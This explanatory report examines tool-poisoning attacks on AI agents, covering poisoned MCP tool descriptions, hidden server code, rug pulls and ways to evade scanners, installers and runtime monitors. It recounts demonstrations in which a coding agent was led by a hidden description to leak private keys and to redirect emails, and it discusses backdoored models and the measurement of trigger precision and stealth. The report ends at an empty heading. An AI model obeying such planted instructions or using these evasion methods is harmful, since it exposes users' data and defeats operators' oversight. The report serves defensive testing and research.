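# Stealth and specificity in tool-poisoning attacks on AI agents

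## Poisoned tools and how they reach an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as writing text. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like read a file, search a database or send an email. Outside suppliers write many of these tools, along with the descriptions the model uses to work out what each tool is for. Tool poisoning means tampering with a tool's description, code or output so that an agent misbehaves when it uses the tool, or even when it only reads the description. Such an attack is stealthy if the people responsible for the agent do not notice it. It is specific if it produces one chosen behaviour under chosen conditions and changes nothing else.

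### One request, from the user to the result

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in New York. The model has no live weather data, so the assistant has to find a tool that has it. In many products it finds one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In MCP's terms, the host is the application the user interacts with, the client is a connector inside that application, and the server is a separate program that offers tools. A server may run on the user's own machine or on a supplier's computer.

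Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, uses this same weather example. The client first requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the parameters, usually with a short note on each parameter. The weather tool has a one-line description and a single parameter, the location, with a note that it takes a city name or zip code. The host adds this text and the user's question to the model's context (the text from which the model generates its next output). The model then produces a structured call that names the tool and gives "New York" as the location. The client forwards the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the context, and the model either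 answers or makes another call.

A long task repeats this loop many times, and nearly everything between the user's one-sentence request and the one-sentence reply passes from program to program. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can choose and call them without a person selecting them, although many hosts add a confirmation step.

Agent skills reach the model by a similar path. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a type of task, such as preparing an expense report in a company's house format. The instructions enter the model's context, and the agent may run the scripts with its existing permissions, so one package can carry both harmful text and harmful code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification overview now lists an optional extension that lets MCP servers supply skills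 as well as tools.

The supply of tools is large. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 18,000 servers on one public directory about a year after the protocol appeared. In July 2026 the protocol's project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems make many of these downloads, so they are only a loose guide to use. Still, few operators (the people or organisations that deploy agents and choose their tools) can have read everything they connect.

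### Where an attacker can tamper

Whoever controls a server writes the tool descriptions, parameter notes and tool responses that the model reads. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) traced this text through eleven frameworks for building agents and, as a baseline, OpenAI's plain programming interface. All three kinds of text reached the model word for word, and the paper reports finding no check in the code designed to stop poisoning. Finished products can add their own checks on top of a framework, so the finding applies to the frameworks and not to every agent built with them.

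The tool's description is the attacker's earliest opportunity to influence the agent. It enters the context before the user has asked for anything and stays there while the model plans, so a poisoned description can affect a task even if the agent never calls the tool. Parameter notes matter later, when the model fills in the details of a call. A tampered note can lead the model to put private data into a field that the tool has no legitimate need for, and the call then sends that data to the server.

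A tool's entry may also include annotations, which are optional labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". In a March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) described a client that might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. A false label could therefore remove the only step at which a person would have reviewed the tool's use.

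Tampering with a tool's code need not mislead the model. The tool's description can be accurate but incomplete, and the model can call the tool correctly, because the harm happens when the server runs the function. In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe tools that work as advertised in ordinary use but contain hidden logic for particular circumstances. They also describe a less direct route, in which a legitimate tool installs additional software packages, one of which is malicious.

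Attackers can also poison a tool's output. A tool with a clean description can return false data, or text that the model treats as an instruction for its next step.

Any of these parts can also change after the operator has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The server should notify subscribed clients of changes, but the notice goes to software, and the *Tools* document does not require the client to ask anyone for approval again. A supplier that runs its server remotely can replace the code without altering anything on the operator's machine. The document also permits a server to offer different tools to callers with different authorisation. This is useful for access control, but an operator who inspects the list under one account may not have seen the list that another user's agent receives.

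An attacker seldom has to break into an agent's environment to get a poisoned tool there. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* lists code repositories, package registries, tool-sharing hubs and remotely hosted servers as places to publish one. Shaikh and Montaruli add shared configuration files, which can connect a whole team to a server that one person chose. In some systems the agent itself searches for a suitable tool at run time, and Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker can match a tool's description to common requests so closely that the search ranks it above the legitimate tool. An attacker can also take over an existing tool, or wait until a harmless one has gained users and then update it, to reach users who have already approved the tool.

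### Who sees the tampered part

The parties to the loop see very different amounts of it. Products vary, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Part of the tool | Language model | User | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Receives the full text while the tool is connected | May see it at setup, seldom afterwards | Can read it in the tool list |
| Parameter notes | Receives the full text | Seldom sees them | Can read them in the tool list |
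| Code | Normally receives none of it | Sees none of it | Can inspect an installed package, but not a supplier's remote server |
| Returned output | Receives it, usually in full | Sees a summary, or the agent's account of it | Can read it if the logs keep full results |
| Later update | Receives the new text in place of the old | Often gets no notice | Has to compare versions to find it |

Huang and colleagues examined what users see in seven MCP clients. Five of the seven ran no automatic check on a tool's text before passing it to the model. The coding assistant Cline and Anthropic's command-line client displayed tool descriptions on a configuration page during setup, but the descriptions were hard to find once the agent was working. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every parameter in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values in full. The researchers assume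 that people who face frequent requests start approving them without reading. This is plausible, and it would make a value beyond the edge of the dialog nearly as safe for the attacker as one that never appeared.

The best-known example is older and comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), which gave the attack its name. The company connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to its own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to collect private files from the user's computer and include them in the call. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private login key and a type of file that stores credentials for other services, and sent both to the server. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the stolen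 key.

In a second experiment, the company connected the agent to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. This time the poisoned description contained instructions about the trusted server's email tool. The agent then sent every email to an address the attacker chose, even when the user had named a different recipient. In the conversation, only the details of the call showed the change. The user had no reason to suspect the addition tool, since the agent had not used it.

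A company that sells defences for agents ran these demonstrations on one product and gave no counts of how often the attack failed. The demonstrations establish that the attack was possible, and later studies have measured how often it succeeds across many models. Their lasting contribution is an explanation of how the attack worked. The model received text that the user's screen did not show, and the approval step relied on what the screen showed.

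The current specification only partly addresses this. Its *Tools* document requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but no matching rule covers the description, the field that Invariant Labs used. The Model Context Protocol overview extends the caution to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", but uses a lower-case "should", which has formal force only in capitals under the overview's own convention. The overview also states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, which leaves enforcement to application developers.

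Several other safeguards are only recommended: having a person who can refuse tool calls, showing the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and checking results before the model receives them. Servers must sanitise tool output, but in a poisoning attack the server may belong to the attacker. The exception for trusted servers is the weakest point because neither document gives criteria for trusting a server, and an attacker planning a rug pull earns that trust first.

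### Related attacks and competing definitions

Tool poisoning overlaps with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will come across during its work, such as a web page or an email. In ordinary indirect injection the tool works correctly, so replacing a browser tool that fetched a malicious page with another browser would not help. In tool poisoning the attacker controls the tool, so removing it ends the attack, though it does not undo any damage already done. Invariant Labs and Huang and colleagues both class poisoned descriptions as a special form of indirect prompt injection. This is a fair account of what happens inside the model, which treats a stranger's text as an instruction in both cases. The label fits malicious code in a tool poorly, because the code can do harm without giving the model any instruction.

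Hostile text in a tool's output falls on the border between tool poisoning and prompt injection, because an honest search tool that passes on a hostile page and a dishonest one that writes the text itself may give the model identical words. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, sorts attacks by causal mechanism, so instructions that arrive through web pages, emails or tool outputs can all count as prompt injection. It has a separate class for manipulation of the tool interface and another for attacks that depend on a malicious skill or software package. Knowing who controlled the tool is often more useful to a defender, because it determines whether the tool should be removed.

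A backdoor in a model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, is a different problem from a poisoned tool. An attacker who can influence the training may implant a behaviour that a particular input later triggers. The agent could then have this fault even if all its tools were clean, and changing the tools would not remove it. The term can be confusing because Jiang and colleagues also use "backdoor" for hidden logic in a tool's code.

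The two reference lists that practitioners cite most often define tool poisoning differently. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, has a beta list for MCP called the *MCP Top 10*. It gives tool poisoning one entry (MCP03) and puts supply-chain attacks and dependency tampering in the next (MCP04), so a malicious package with a truthful description would seem to belong in MCP04. Microsoft's *MCP03*, its guidance on the first entry, uses the example of a document summariser with a harmful instruction in its metadata. Huang and colleagues limit the term to attacks through metadata.

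MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers a broader range of changes, including altered parameters and descriptions, hidden logic and redirected outputs, but only in harmless tools that were already part of the agent's environment when an attacker compromised them. The addition tool of April 2025 was malicious from the start, so it would fall under the entry for publishing a poisoned tool instead. Hostile documents retrieved by a harmless tool have a separate entry, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*.

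These differences matter when interpreting published results. A scanner that catches most "tool poisoning" in a test that contains only poisoned descriptions may never have examined any code. Two incident counts can differ because only one includes compromised packages.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker who poisons a tool generally has three aims. The first is for the attack to work, for example by getting the agent to send a file or alter a payment. The second is stealth, which means that the attack goes unnoticed at least until the attacker has what they want. The third is specificity, which means that the attack does only what the attacker intends, so the tool still does its advertised job and people outside the target see nothing odd. Before anyone can measure stealth or specificity, they must specify who should fail to notice the attack and in what respect its effects should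 be limited.

An attack can achieve one aim and miss another, as the email experiment shows. The attack worked, and the user saw no sign of it in the conversation, although anyone who opened the full description would have found the instructions. But it was hardly specific, because it diverted every message regardless of recipient. In a real office, the people waiting for those messages would soon have asked where they were.

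## Stating what an attack targets and from whom it is hidden

No test can refute the claim that a poisoned tool is "stealthy and highly targeted", because the claim does not predict any particular result. A tester should first write down when the attack is meant to act, whom it is meant to affect, what it is meant to do and who is meant not to notice. For Invariant Labs' email experiment, the claim is that whenever the agent sends an email for any user who has connected both servers, the email goes to the attacker's address and the user does not notice from the conversation. An email that reaches its proper recipient counts against this claim, and so does a user who notices the wrong address.

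A tester has to state what an attack targets before seeing the results. Otherwise, if the attack works on six tasks out of ten, the tester can look for something those six have in common and report an attack "targeted" at tasks of that type, with a perfect success rate.

### When, whom and what

An attack can be specific in when it acts, whom it affects and what it does. Its trigger may be a topic in the user's request, a value in a tool call or a date, or the attack may have no trigger. Its victims may be everyone whose agent loads the tool, one company or one person. Its effect may range from changing one field of one record to giving the attacker control of the whole task.

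An attack can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. A tool that deletes every file it can reach, but only on the last day of the month, is narrow in its timing and broad in its effect. A tool that copies one company's data on every call is narrow mainly in its choice of victim. A vendor could fairly describe both as targeted. A short trial would probably miss the month-end deletion, but the copying would happen in every trial at that company and in none elsewhere.

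The distinction also fits a famous attack that long predates AI agents. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described a change he had made to the C compiler. When compiling the Unix login program, the modified compiler produced a version that accepted either the correct password or one that Thompson knew. The trigger was narrow, since ordinary programs compiled normally, and the effect was narrow too, since login still worked for everyone else. But the choice of victim was very broad, because Thompson could have logged in as any user on any system that built its login program with this compiler.

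*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on machine learning along three axes, one of which is specificity. The other two are whether the attacker alters the system's training or only probes the finished system, and whether the attack lets hostile inputs through or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The paper's running example is an intrusion detector, which learns to separate normal network traffic from break-ins. A targeted attacker wants the detector to pass one particular intrusion, while an indiscriminate attacker will accept any. The paper treats specificity as a spectrum, so an attack can be more or less targeted.

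A single axis for specificity was enough for a detector that can only label traffic as normal or hostile, although "targeted" has two meanings even there. It refers to a chosen intrusion when the attacker wants to get something through, and to a chosen person or service when the attacker wants to make the system unusable. An agent can take many different actions, so a claim about an attack on an agent has to state the attack's effect separately.

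*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. At a lower level, it separates kinds of poisoning by how specific they are. Some poisoning degrades a model generally, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning affects any input that contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Specificity also helps hide a backdoor, because according to the glossary, a hidden trigger must be rare in normal operation so that the system stays useful and its users do not become suspicious.

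However, NIST's vocabulary does not apply directly to tools, because Vassilev and colleagues reserve "poisoning" for attacks on a model's training. A hostile tool description is closest to what they call indirect prompt injection. Malicious code on a tool's server would mostly fall outside their scope, since they leave attacks that resemble ordinary hacking to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The research they cover under "targeted poisoning" concerns training data, so its success rates cannot replace measurements of attacks on tools.

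Truong-Le and colleagues' classification of attacks on agents is closer to the division needed here. They identified 284 distinct attacks in the literature and recorded each one's activation condition, objective and impact in separate fields. Of the 70 attacks they classed as aimed at tools and MCP, 53 activate when the agent selects or calls a tool. That condition is still coarse, because it covers both a tool that misbehaves on every call and one that misbehaves on one call in a thousand. They also recorded the component under attack, but had no field for the people or organisations the attacker is targeting.

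### Who might notice

Thompson's compiler also shows why stealth must be defined relative to an observer. He expected even a casual reader of the compiler's source code to become suspicious of his first version, so he added a second piece of hidden code that recognised the compiler's source and reinserted both pieces whenever the compiler compiled itself. After building one such compiler, he could delete the tampering from the source. Every later copy would still contain it, but someone who read every line of the source would find nothing.

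*Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson actually deployed the compiler internally, and that someone in another department noticed the compiled file growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the attack was hidden from anyone reading the source code yet could be detected from the file's size.

Published work often doesn't say from whom an attack is hidden. Vassilev and colleagues use "stealthy" both for altered inputs that people cannot perceive and for poisoned training samples that statistical filtering fails to catch. An attack could escape human notice but be caught by a filter, or the reverse. A tool-poisoning attack has at least six possible observers.

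| Observer | What it can examine | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Registry scanner, an automatic check where the tool is published | Description, parameter notes and any code in the package | Code on a remote server, and the other tools an agent will have |
| Installer, the person who approves and connects the tool | The listing, the settings and the results of a few trial calls | Behaviour under conditions the trial calls did not meet |
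| The agent's own model | The task, the connected tools' descriptions and the returned output | The tool's code, and often whether a plausible output is true |
| User | The request, any approval dialogs and the final answer | Most descriptions and intermediate results |
| Runtime monitor, software that checks the agent's actions as they happen | Calls, the values in them and often the outputs | What a remote server does with data after receiving it |
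| Investigator reading logs | Stored records, with the knowledge that something went wrong | Anything the logs did not keep |

The model is an unusual observer because the attacker often needs it to read the poisoned text. Stealth then means that the model does not treat the text as suspicious, or at least does not warn anyone. If the tampering is in the tool's code, there may be nothing for the model to find. Jiang and colleagues note that a backdoor of this kind can operate without visibly changing the agent's reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working toward an answer. A monitor that reads only those traces would miss the attack too.

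Truong-Le and colleagues warn that an agent may spread a dangerous action over several harmless-looking steps, or give its approver a misleading reason for it. A monitor or human approver judging one call at a time could then approve every step.

The observers are not independent either. Users learn much of what happened from the agent's account, so an attack that deceives the model will often deceive the user as well. Investigators depend on what the monitor and other software recorded. Getting past five of the six observers may therefore amount to only two or three separate successes.

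A stealth claim also needs a time limit. An investigator who reconstructs a theft after a month has noticed it, but the attacker may have needed to hide it for only a day. A tester can check whether an attack goes "unnoticed by the user until the payment clears" but can't confirm that it is "undetectable", because someone could still detect it after the test ends.

### When the harmful tool is not the one in use

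A poisoned description can also cause harm through another tool, as in the email experiment, where the agent never called the addition tool. Someone who installed the addition tool and tested it by itself would have got correct sums. A monitor that logged only tool calls would have recorded the trusted email tool sending a message, and nothing from the malicious server. An investigator tracing the message would have started with the email tool's supplier, and could have reached the malicious server's supplier only if the logs preserved the tool descriptions in the model's context at the time.

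This arrangement also limits the victims to agents that have both tools. A tester who loads only the poisoned tool will not trigger the attack, however many trials they run. The claim should therefore list the other tools the agent has.

*Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a related attack in which the agent does call the malicious tool. In their example, a legitimate video search tool needs its input in a particular format. The malicious tool offers to prepare that input, so the agent calls it before each search. It formats the input properly unless the search concerns a certain political candidate. Then it substitutes search terms that will bring up damaging material. The code that decides this can run entirely on the attacker's server, where neither the scanner nor the installer can inspect it. An investigator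 would find the malicious tool in the logs, but it would look like an ordinary formatting step.

The researchers built a program that generates such tools automatically and tested it against 66 real tools from two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. For at least 75% of them, the malicious tool inserted itself into the agent's sequence of calls. Of those, it could collect information from 72% and corrupt the results of 68%. The attack works widely, but these figures don't measure whether a person would have noticed it.

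Li and colleagues give a formal condition for such a tool to blend in, which they call context-aligned execution. In every context, the agent's output with the malicious tool present must stay close in meaning to its output with only legitimate tools. The search for the candidate violates a strict reading of this condition, because the user gets different videos. Their informal version requires only that the tool's function and output fit the task, and false information can do that. The informal version is therefore a reasonable standard for hiding from a model or a hurried user, who judge whether an answer is plausible, but a poor one for hiding from someone who can check the answer.

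### When the tool changes after approval

In a rug pull, the scanner and the installer may both have done their work correctly, but on a version the agent no longer uses. An operator can compare a rewritten description with the old version, but a change to the code on the supplier's own server leaves evidence only in what the tool does. Li and colleagues add that a malicious tool can load its description from the attacker's server, so reviewing the installed package does not show what text the model will receive.

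A written claim about an attack should treat the date a tool changes as part of the trigger condition. The attack could not have acted during a test that ended before that date, so a clean result is no evidence about the later version. Any statement that a tool passed review should always give the version and date, though for a remote server even the version number is an unverified claim by the supplier.

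### A worked example: the invoice tool

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An outside software firm runs one of the agent's tools on its own server. The tool takes an invoice number and returns the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account to pay. An attacker has changed the server's code so that the tool returns an account the attacker controls for any invoice above €20,000 and the correct record for every other invoice. Nobody has changed the tool's description, which is accurate but doesn't mention the substituted account.

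The condition is an amount above €20,000. The claim must specify what happens at exactly €20,000 and how the tool treats invoices in other currencies. How often the condition occurs depends on the company. A café might receive one such invoice a year, which would meet NIST's requirement of a rare trigger. At a shipyard, most invoices could be above €20,000, so the same code would fail that requirement, and unpaid suppliers would start complaining within weeks.

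The victims are all the companies that use the tool and have invoices above the threshold, and the suppliers who go unpaid. The attacker could narrow this broad group to one company by checking which customer's account made the request, without changing the threshold or the effect.

The attack changes a single field, but a tester might count it as successful either when the tool returns the wrong account or when the agent pays that account. An agent that compares the account with a separate list of known suppliers may stop at the mismatch. The attack has then succeeded only if the targeted behaviour is a false record rather than a payment. Either definition is defensible, as long as the tester chooses it before running the trials and reports it.

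The scanner is unlikely to detect the attack because it can read the accurate description but not the remote code. The installer probably tries a few invoices, and if all of them are small, the tool returns the right answer each time. The model receives an account number in the usual format, with nothing to suggest it is false unless the task also includes an earlier payment to the same supplier. The user reads that the agent has paid the right supplier the right amount. A runtime monitor that checks only whether the agent may use the payment tool will allow the payment, but one that holds payments to unfamiliar accounts could catch it. The investigator can find the false account if the logs kept the tool's full output, but probably won't look until a supplier asks why its invoice is still unpaid.

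The complete claim might then read: "When an invoice exceeds €20,000, the tool returns the attacker's account to any customer that asks. At or below that sum, it returns the correct record, and it never changes any other field. Neither the registry's scanner nor the user notices within 30 days of the first affected payment." A wrong account on a €500 invoice would refute the part about when the attack acts, and a wrong due date would refute the part about its effect. If large invoices came back with the correct account, the attack would have failed. If the user questioned a payment in the first week, the attack would have worked but not stayed hidden from that user.

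Attacks with the same condition, victims and effect can be hidden from different observers. If the attacker tampers with the description of a calendar tool on the same agent instead of the invoice tool, so that the model itself changes the account when it pays a large invoice, the hostile text is visible to both the scanner and the model. The logs show a correct lookup followed by a wrong payment, which gives an investigator reason to suspect the model or the payment tool. If the attacker instead keeps the original method but waits until the company's one-month trial is over, the claim needs a start date. The installer's clean results from the trial then have no bearing on the claim, however many large invoices the trial included.

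## Measuring specificity

The claim about the invoice tool predicts one result for invoices above €20,000 and another for invoices at or below it, so a test needs both kinds. A tester who tries only invoices above €20,000 will learn how often the attack works on them, but won't be able to distinguish it from a cruder attack that substitutes the account on every invoice.

### The matched trial

A matched trial runs the same tasks with and without the trigger condition, and with and without the poisoned tool. For the invoice tool, the tester might take 200 real invoices and make six copies of each, changing only the amount so that one copy is above €20,000 and five are at or below it. The agent processes every copy twice, once with the poisoned tool and once with a legitimate version that returns the correct record. Since everything else stays the same, any difference in the results comes from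 the amount, the tool or chance.

Some of the smaller amounts should be near misses, which almost meet the condition. For this tool, they include an invoice for exactly €20,000 and one for 21,000 in a currency worth less than the euro. Testing near misses shows when the attack actually triggers, which may differ from the claimed condition.

| Trial | Legitimate tool | Poisoned tool |
|---|---|---|
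| Condition met (€25,000) | Errors that happen anyway on large invoices | Attack successes |
| Near miss (exactly €20,000) | Errors that happen anyway near the threshold | Misfires at the boundary |
| Condition clearly absent (€500) | Errors that happen anyway on small invoices | Misfires in ordinary use |

The column for the legitimate tool matters because agents make mistakes even without an attack. If an agent sometimes emails the wrong colleague, a test of an attack that diverts email has to account for those errors.

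Three figures summarise the results:

- Attack success rate = triggered trials in which the targeted behaviour occurs ÷ all triggered trials
- False-trigger rate = untriggered trials in which the targeted behaviour occurs ÷ all untriggered trials
- Change in task success rate = share of tasks completed with the poisoned tool − share of the same tasks completed with the legitimate tool

The first two use only trials with the poisoned tool. The tester should calculate the third separately for triggered and untriggered trials, because an attack may ruin the user's task only when it acts.

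Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the attacker's goal as a policy with two modes. A policy, π, is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes, o, into an action. If t is the trigger, the attacker wants:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π⋆(o) otherwise

Here π† is the malicious mode and π⋆ is the agent's normal behaviour. The attack success rate tests the first half of the definition, that the agent follows π† when triggered. Testing the second half, that it otherwise follows π⋆, requires both the false-trigger rate and the change in task success on untriggered trials, because an agent can depart from normal behaviour by entering the malicious mode without the trigger or by completing fewer of its tasks.

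The researchers wrote this definition for triggers that a model learns in training. The code on a poisoned tool's server can respond to things the agent never observes, such as which customer is calling, so for a tool, o should cover all the circumstances of the call.

These rates measure when an attack acts. They can also measure whom it affects if the tester repeats the tasks from the accounts of customers the attacker does not mean to harm and counts those trials as untriggered. To check what else the attack changes, the tester has to compare the rest of each triggered trial, such as the invoice's due date and the agent's other calls, with the same trial under the legitimate tool.

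### Scoring without the labels

A bad scoring rule can spoil a well-matched trial, as Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found of their own earlier experiment in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*. They had given four small open models mock tools with accompanying text that was either clean, had poisoned tool descriptions, or had a poisoned summary of what the tools could do. The results seemed to separate perfectly, with successful attacks under the poisoned versions and none under the clean one.

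The scoring program had produced this separation. It received a flag showing whether a trial used poisoned text and could record an attack only if the flag was set. With the flag set, it counted an agent's use of two tools as a successful attack, even if the user had asked for those two steps. It counted the same two calls as ordinary work when the text was clean.

Such a rule distorts both rates. The false-trigger rate is always zero because no clean trial can count as an attack. The attack success rate rises with every ordinary task the agent completes while the poisoned text is present.

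Ahmed and Abbas then rescored the experiment's 180 distinct requests on what the agent did, using only the calls that ran, the plan the user had authorised, and any protected text that reached an unauthorised recipient. Of the 70 requests that the old rule had labelled as successful attacks or attempts, 58 were authorised work done correctly. Three transfers of protected data, which the old rule had put in a more severe class, remained after the rescoring, as did one unauthorised message. All four came from the same model when poisoned text was present. They are real security failures, but a much weaker result than the original one.

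Blind scoring keeps the labels from influencing the scores by withholding them until every trial has been scored. For the invoice tool, a scorer could check whether the payment went to an account missing from the company's verified list of suppliers, which doesn't require knowing whether the tool was poisoned. Scoring full transcripts requires more safeguards, whether a person or a language model does it, because a transcript containing the poisoned description reveals the label.

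The researchers also offer a simple check for any scoring rule. If the record of the agent's behaviour stays the same and the score changes when only the label that records whether the trial was poisoned is changed, the rule is using the label. When they changed only this label in their old data, 31 attacks that had been scored as successful no longer were.

A rule can pass this check and still be a poor definition of an attack. Two reviewers who did not know which text each agent had received agreed on all 96 requests they examined, but disagreed with the corrected program on four. One disagreement was over whether the unauthorised message had completed the attacker's objective or only attempted it. Blinding cannot settle that, so the tester has to define success beforehand.

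The other 84 requests, including all 45 to one model, produced output that did not meet the test software's requirements for a valid tool call. Counting these as resisted attacks would have made that model look perfectly safe. Testers should report unusable trials separately and say whether the total used to calculate the rates includes them.

### What 1,000 trials without a misfire establish

Suppose the tester counts the invoice attack as successful when the agent pays the attacker's account. With the poisoned tool, this happens in 190 of the 200 trials with invoices above €20,000 and in none of the 1,000 trials with invoices at or below that amount. The attack success rate for invoices above €20,000 is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%.

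The observed false-trigger rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the tool misfired on 0.3% of smaller invoices, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a misfire would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For any large number of trials without a misfire, the 95% upper bound is about three divided by the number of trials.

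At a rate of 0.3%, the tool would misfire 30 times in 10,000 calls, and each misfire would leave an untargeted supplier unpaid. The results support the claim that the tool misfires on fewer than about 0.3% of smaller invoices, but not that it never misfires. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no misfire, while a single misfire in the original 1,000 would have raised it to nearly 0.5%.

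This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials often are not. Ahmed and Abbas recorded 10,200 runs, but these contained only 180 distinct requests, built from 15 tasks. They set their models to choose the most likely next piece of text every time, so identical requests got identical answers. If the invoice tester had run 50 invoices 20 times each, with a tool and a model that always gave the same result for the same invoice, the bound would be about 6%, because only 50 of the trials would provide any information. Repeats are more useful when a model's answers vary, but they still provide no information about invoices outside the 50.

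The bound also applies only to invoices like those in the test. If 200 of the 1,000 were for exactly €20,000, the upper bound for that amount alone is about 1.5%, five times the overall figure. An attack is most likely to trigger by mistake on amounts close to its threshold, so the results should report these near misses separately.

Changes in task success need an interval too. Suppose the agent completes 960 of the 1,000 smaller-invoice tasks with the legitimate tool and 955 with the poisoned one. Success falls by half a percentage point. If the tester treats the two sets as separate samples, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 1.3. Comparing the results task by task usually narrows the interval, which is another advantage of matching.

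### Conditions that a model has to interpret

The invoice tool's code compares an amount with €20,000, so the same amount always gives the same result. If the attacker writes the condition into a tool's description instead, the language model has to determine whether it is met. The model may overlook the condition or interpret it more broadly than the attacker intended.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies instructions that lie dormant in an agent until a later request. For one model, the success rate ranged from 12% to 88% depending on the kind of condition meant to trigger them. A low success rate alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the condition or recognised it and still did not act.

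The 88% at the upper end is just as hard to interpret because the comparison has no success rate for requests that lack the condition. It could come from a selective attack or from one that acts on almost anything. A model that reads a condition loosely will tend to raise both the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate. A tester should therefore vary the wording of both the triggered tasks and the near misses, and repeat the trial when the operator changes the model. A condition in code needs less of this testing, since the code does not change when the model does.

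*PoisonBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, shows why near misses matter. It covers attacks that corrupt the training data that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to give worse answers when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and to answer normally for 2022 and 2023, then tested them on years that had not appeared in the training.

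For one model, Llama-3-8b, a separate model scored helpfulness at about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. The scores for 2026 and 2027, which the attack had never used, were 28 and 32. Llama-3-8b had apparently learned something closer to "2024 or later" than to the two years in its training data.

A tester who compared only 2024 with 2020 would have found a sharp contrast and reported a precise trigger. The results for 2026 count as misfires if the claimed trigger is two particular years, but not if it is any year from 2024 onwards.

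### Different quantities called "stealth"

Fu and colleagues also report a "stealthiness score", which measures how little the poisoned model's behaviour changes when the trigger is absent. In their main experiment, the attacker wants the model to mention a chosen name, such as a company or politician. They compare how often the name appears in three situations:

- Attack success = frequency with the trigger − frequency in a clean model
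- Stealthiness score = 1 − |frequency without the trigger − frequency in a clean model|

Subtracting the clean model's frequency is sensible because an ordinary model sometimes mentions these names too. But a model can behave normally without the trigger, and so get a high stealthiness score, mainly because the attack barely affected it. This happened with Yi-1.5-9b, which averaged a stealthiness score of 99.4 out of 100 across four names, with an attack success of only 0.7 percentage points. Qwen-1.5-14b had nearly the same stealthiness score, 99.3, with an attack success of 81.9 points.

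A score of 99 can also hide a large relative change. If a clean model mentions a company in one answer out of 1,000 and the poisoned model does so in 11 out of 1,000 without the trigger, the score is still 99. Bigger failures do show up in the score. For one company name, Llama-2-13b scored only 83.8, which means the name's frequency without the trigger had changed by about 16 percentage points.

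The benchmark has a separate measure, "locality", for side effects when the trigger is present, which is roughly whether an attack does only what the attacker chose. Qwen-1.5-14b, the model on which the attack worked best, did poorly on this measure. When another language model compared answers for helpfulness, it chose the clean version's answers over reference answers 58% of the time. After attacks with the four names, that fell to between 26% and 51%. So a model can score 99 for stealthiness even when the same attack makes its triggered answers noticeably worse.

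Other researchers use "stealth" for different measurements. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies coding models with backdoors that make them issue harmful tool calls. It defines stealth as the false-trigger rate, so a lower rate means a stealthier attack. In their main experiments, Boisvert and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it succeeds while the agent still completes its tasks. In an appendix, they instead measure stealth by whether safety software flags the agent's inputs and actions.

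| Source | What "stealth" measures | Stealthier when |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Similarity to a clean model without the trigger | The score is higher |
| Syros and colleagues | Targeted behaviour on inputs without the trigger | The rate is lower |
| Boisvert and colleagues, main experiments | Tasks completed by an agent whose backdoor works | Task success is higher |
| Boisvert and colleagues, appendix | Attacks flagged by safety software | Fewer attacks are flagged |

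Only the last of these involves an observer who is looking for an attack. The first two concern specificity, and the third concerns how useful the agent remains. The first three still bear on stealth, since an installer may see only untriggered behaviour. But a tool with a false-trigger rate of zero can have a description that reveals the attack to anyone who reads it. Two claims of "99% stealth" are therefore comparable only if both studies counted the same thing.

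### Two-mode agents on two benchmarks

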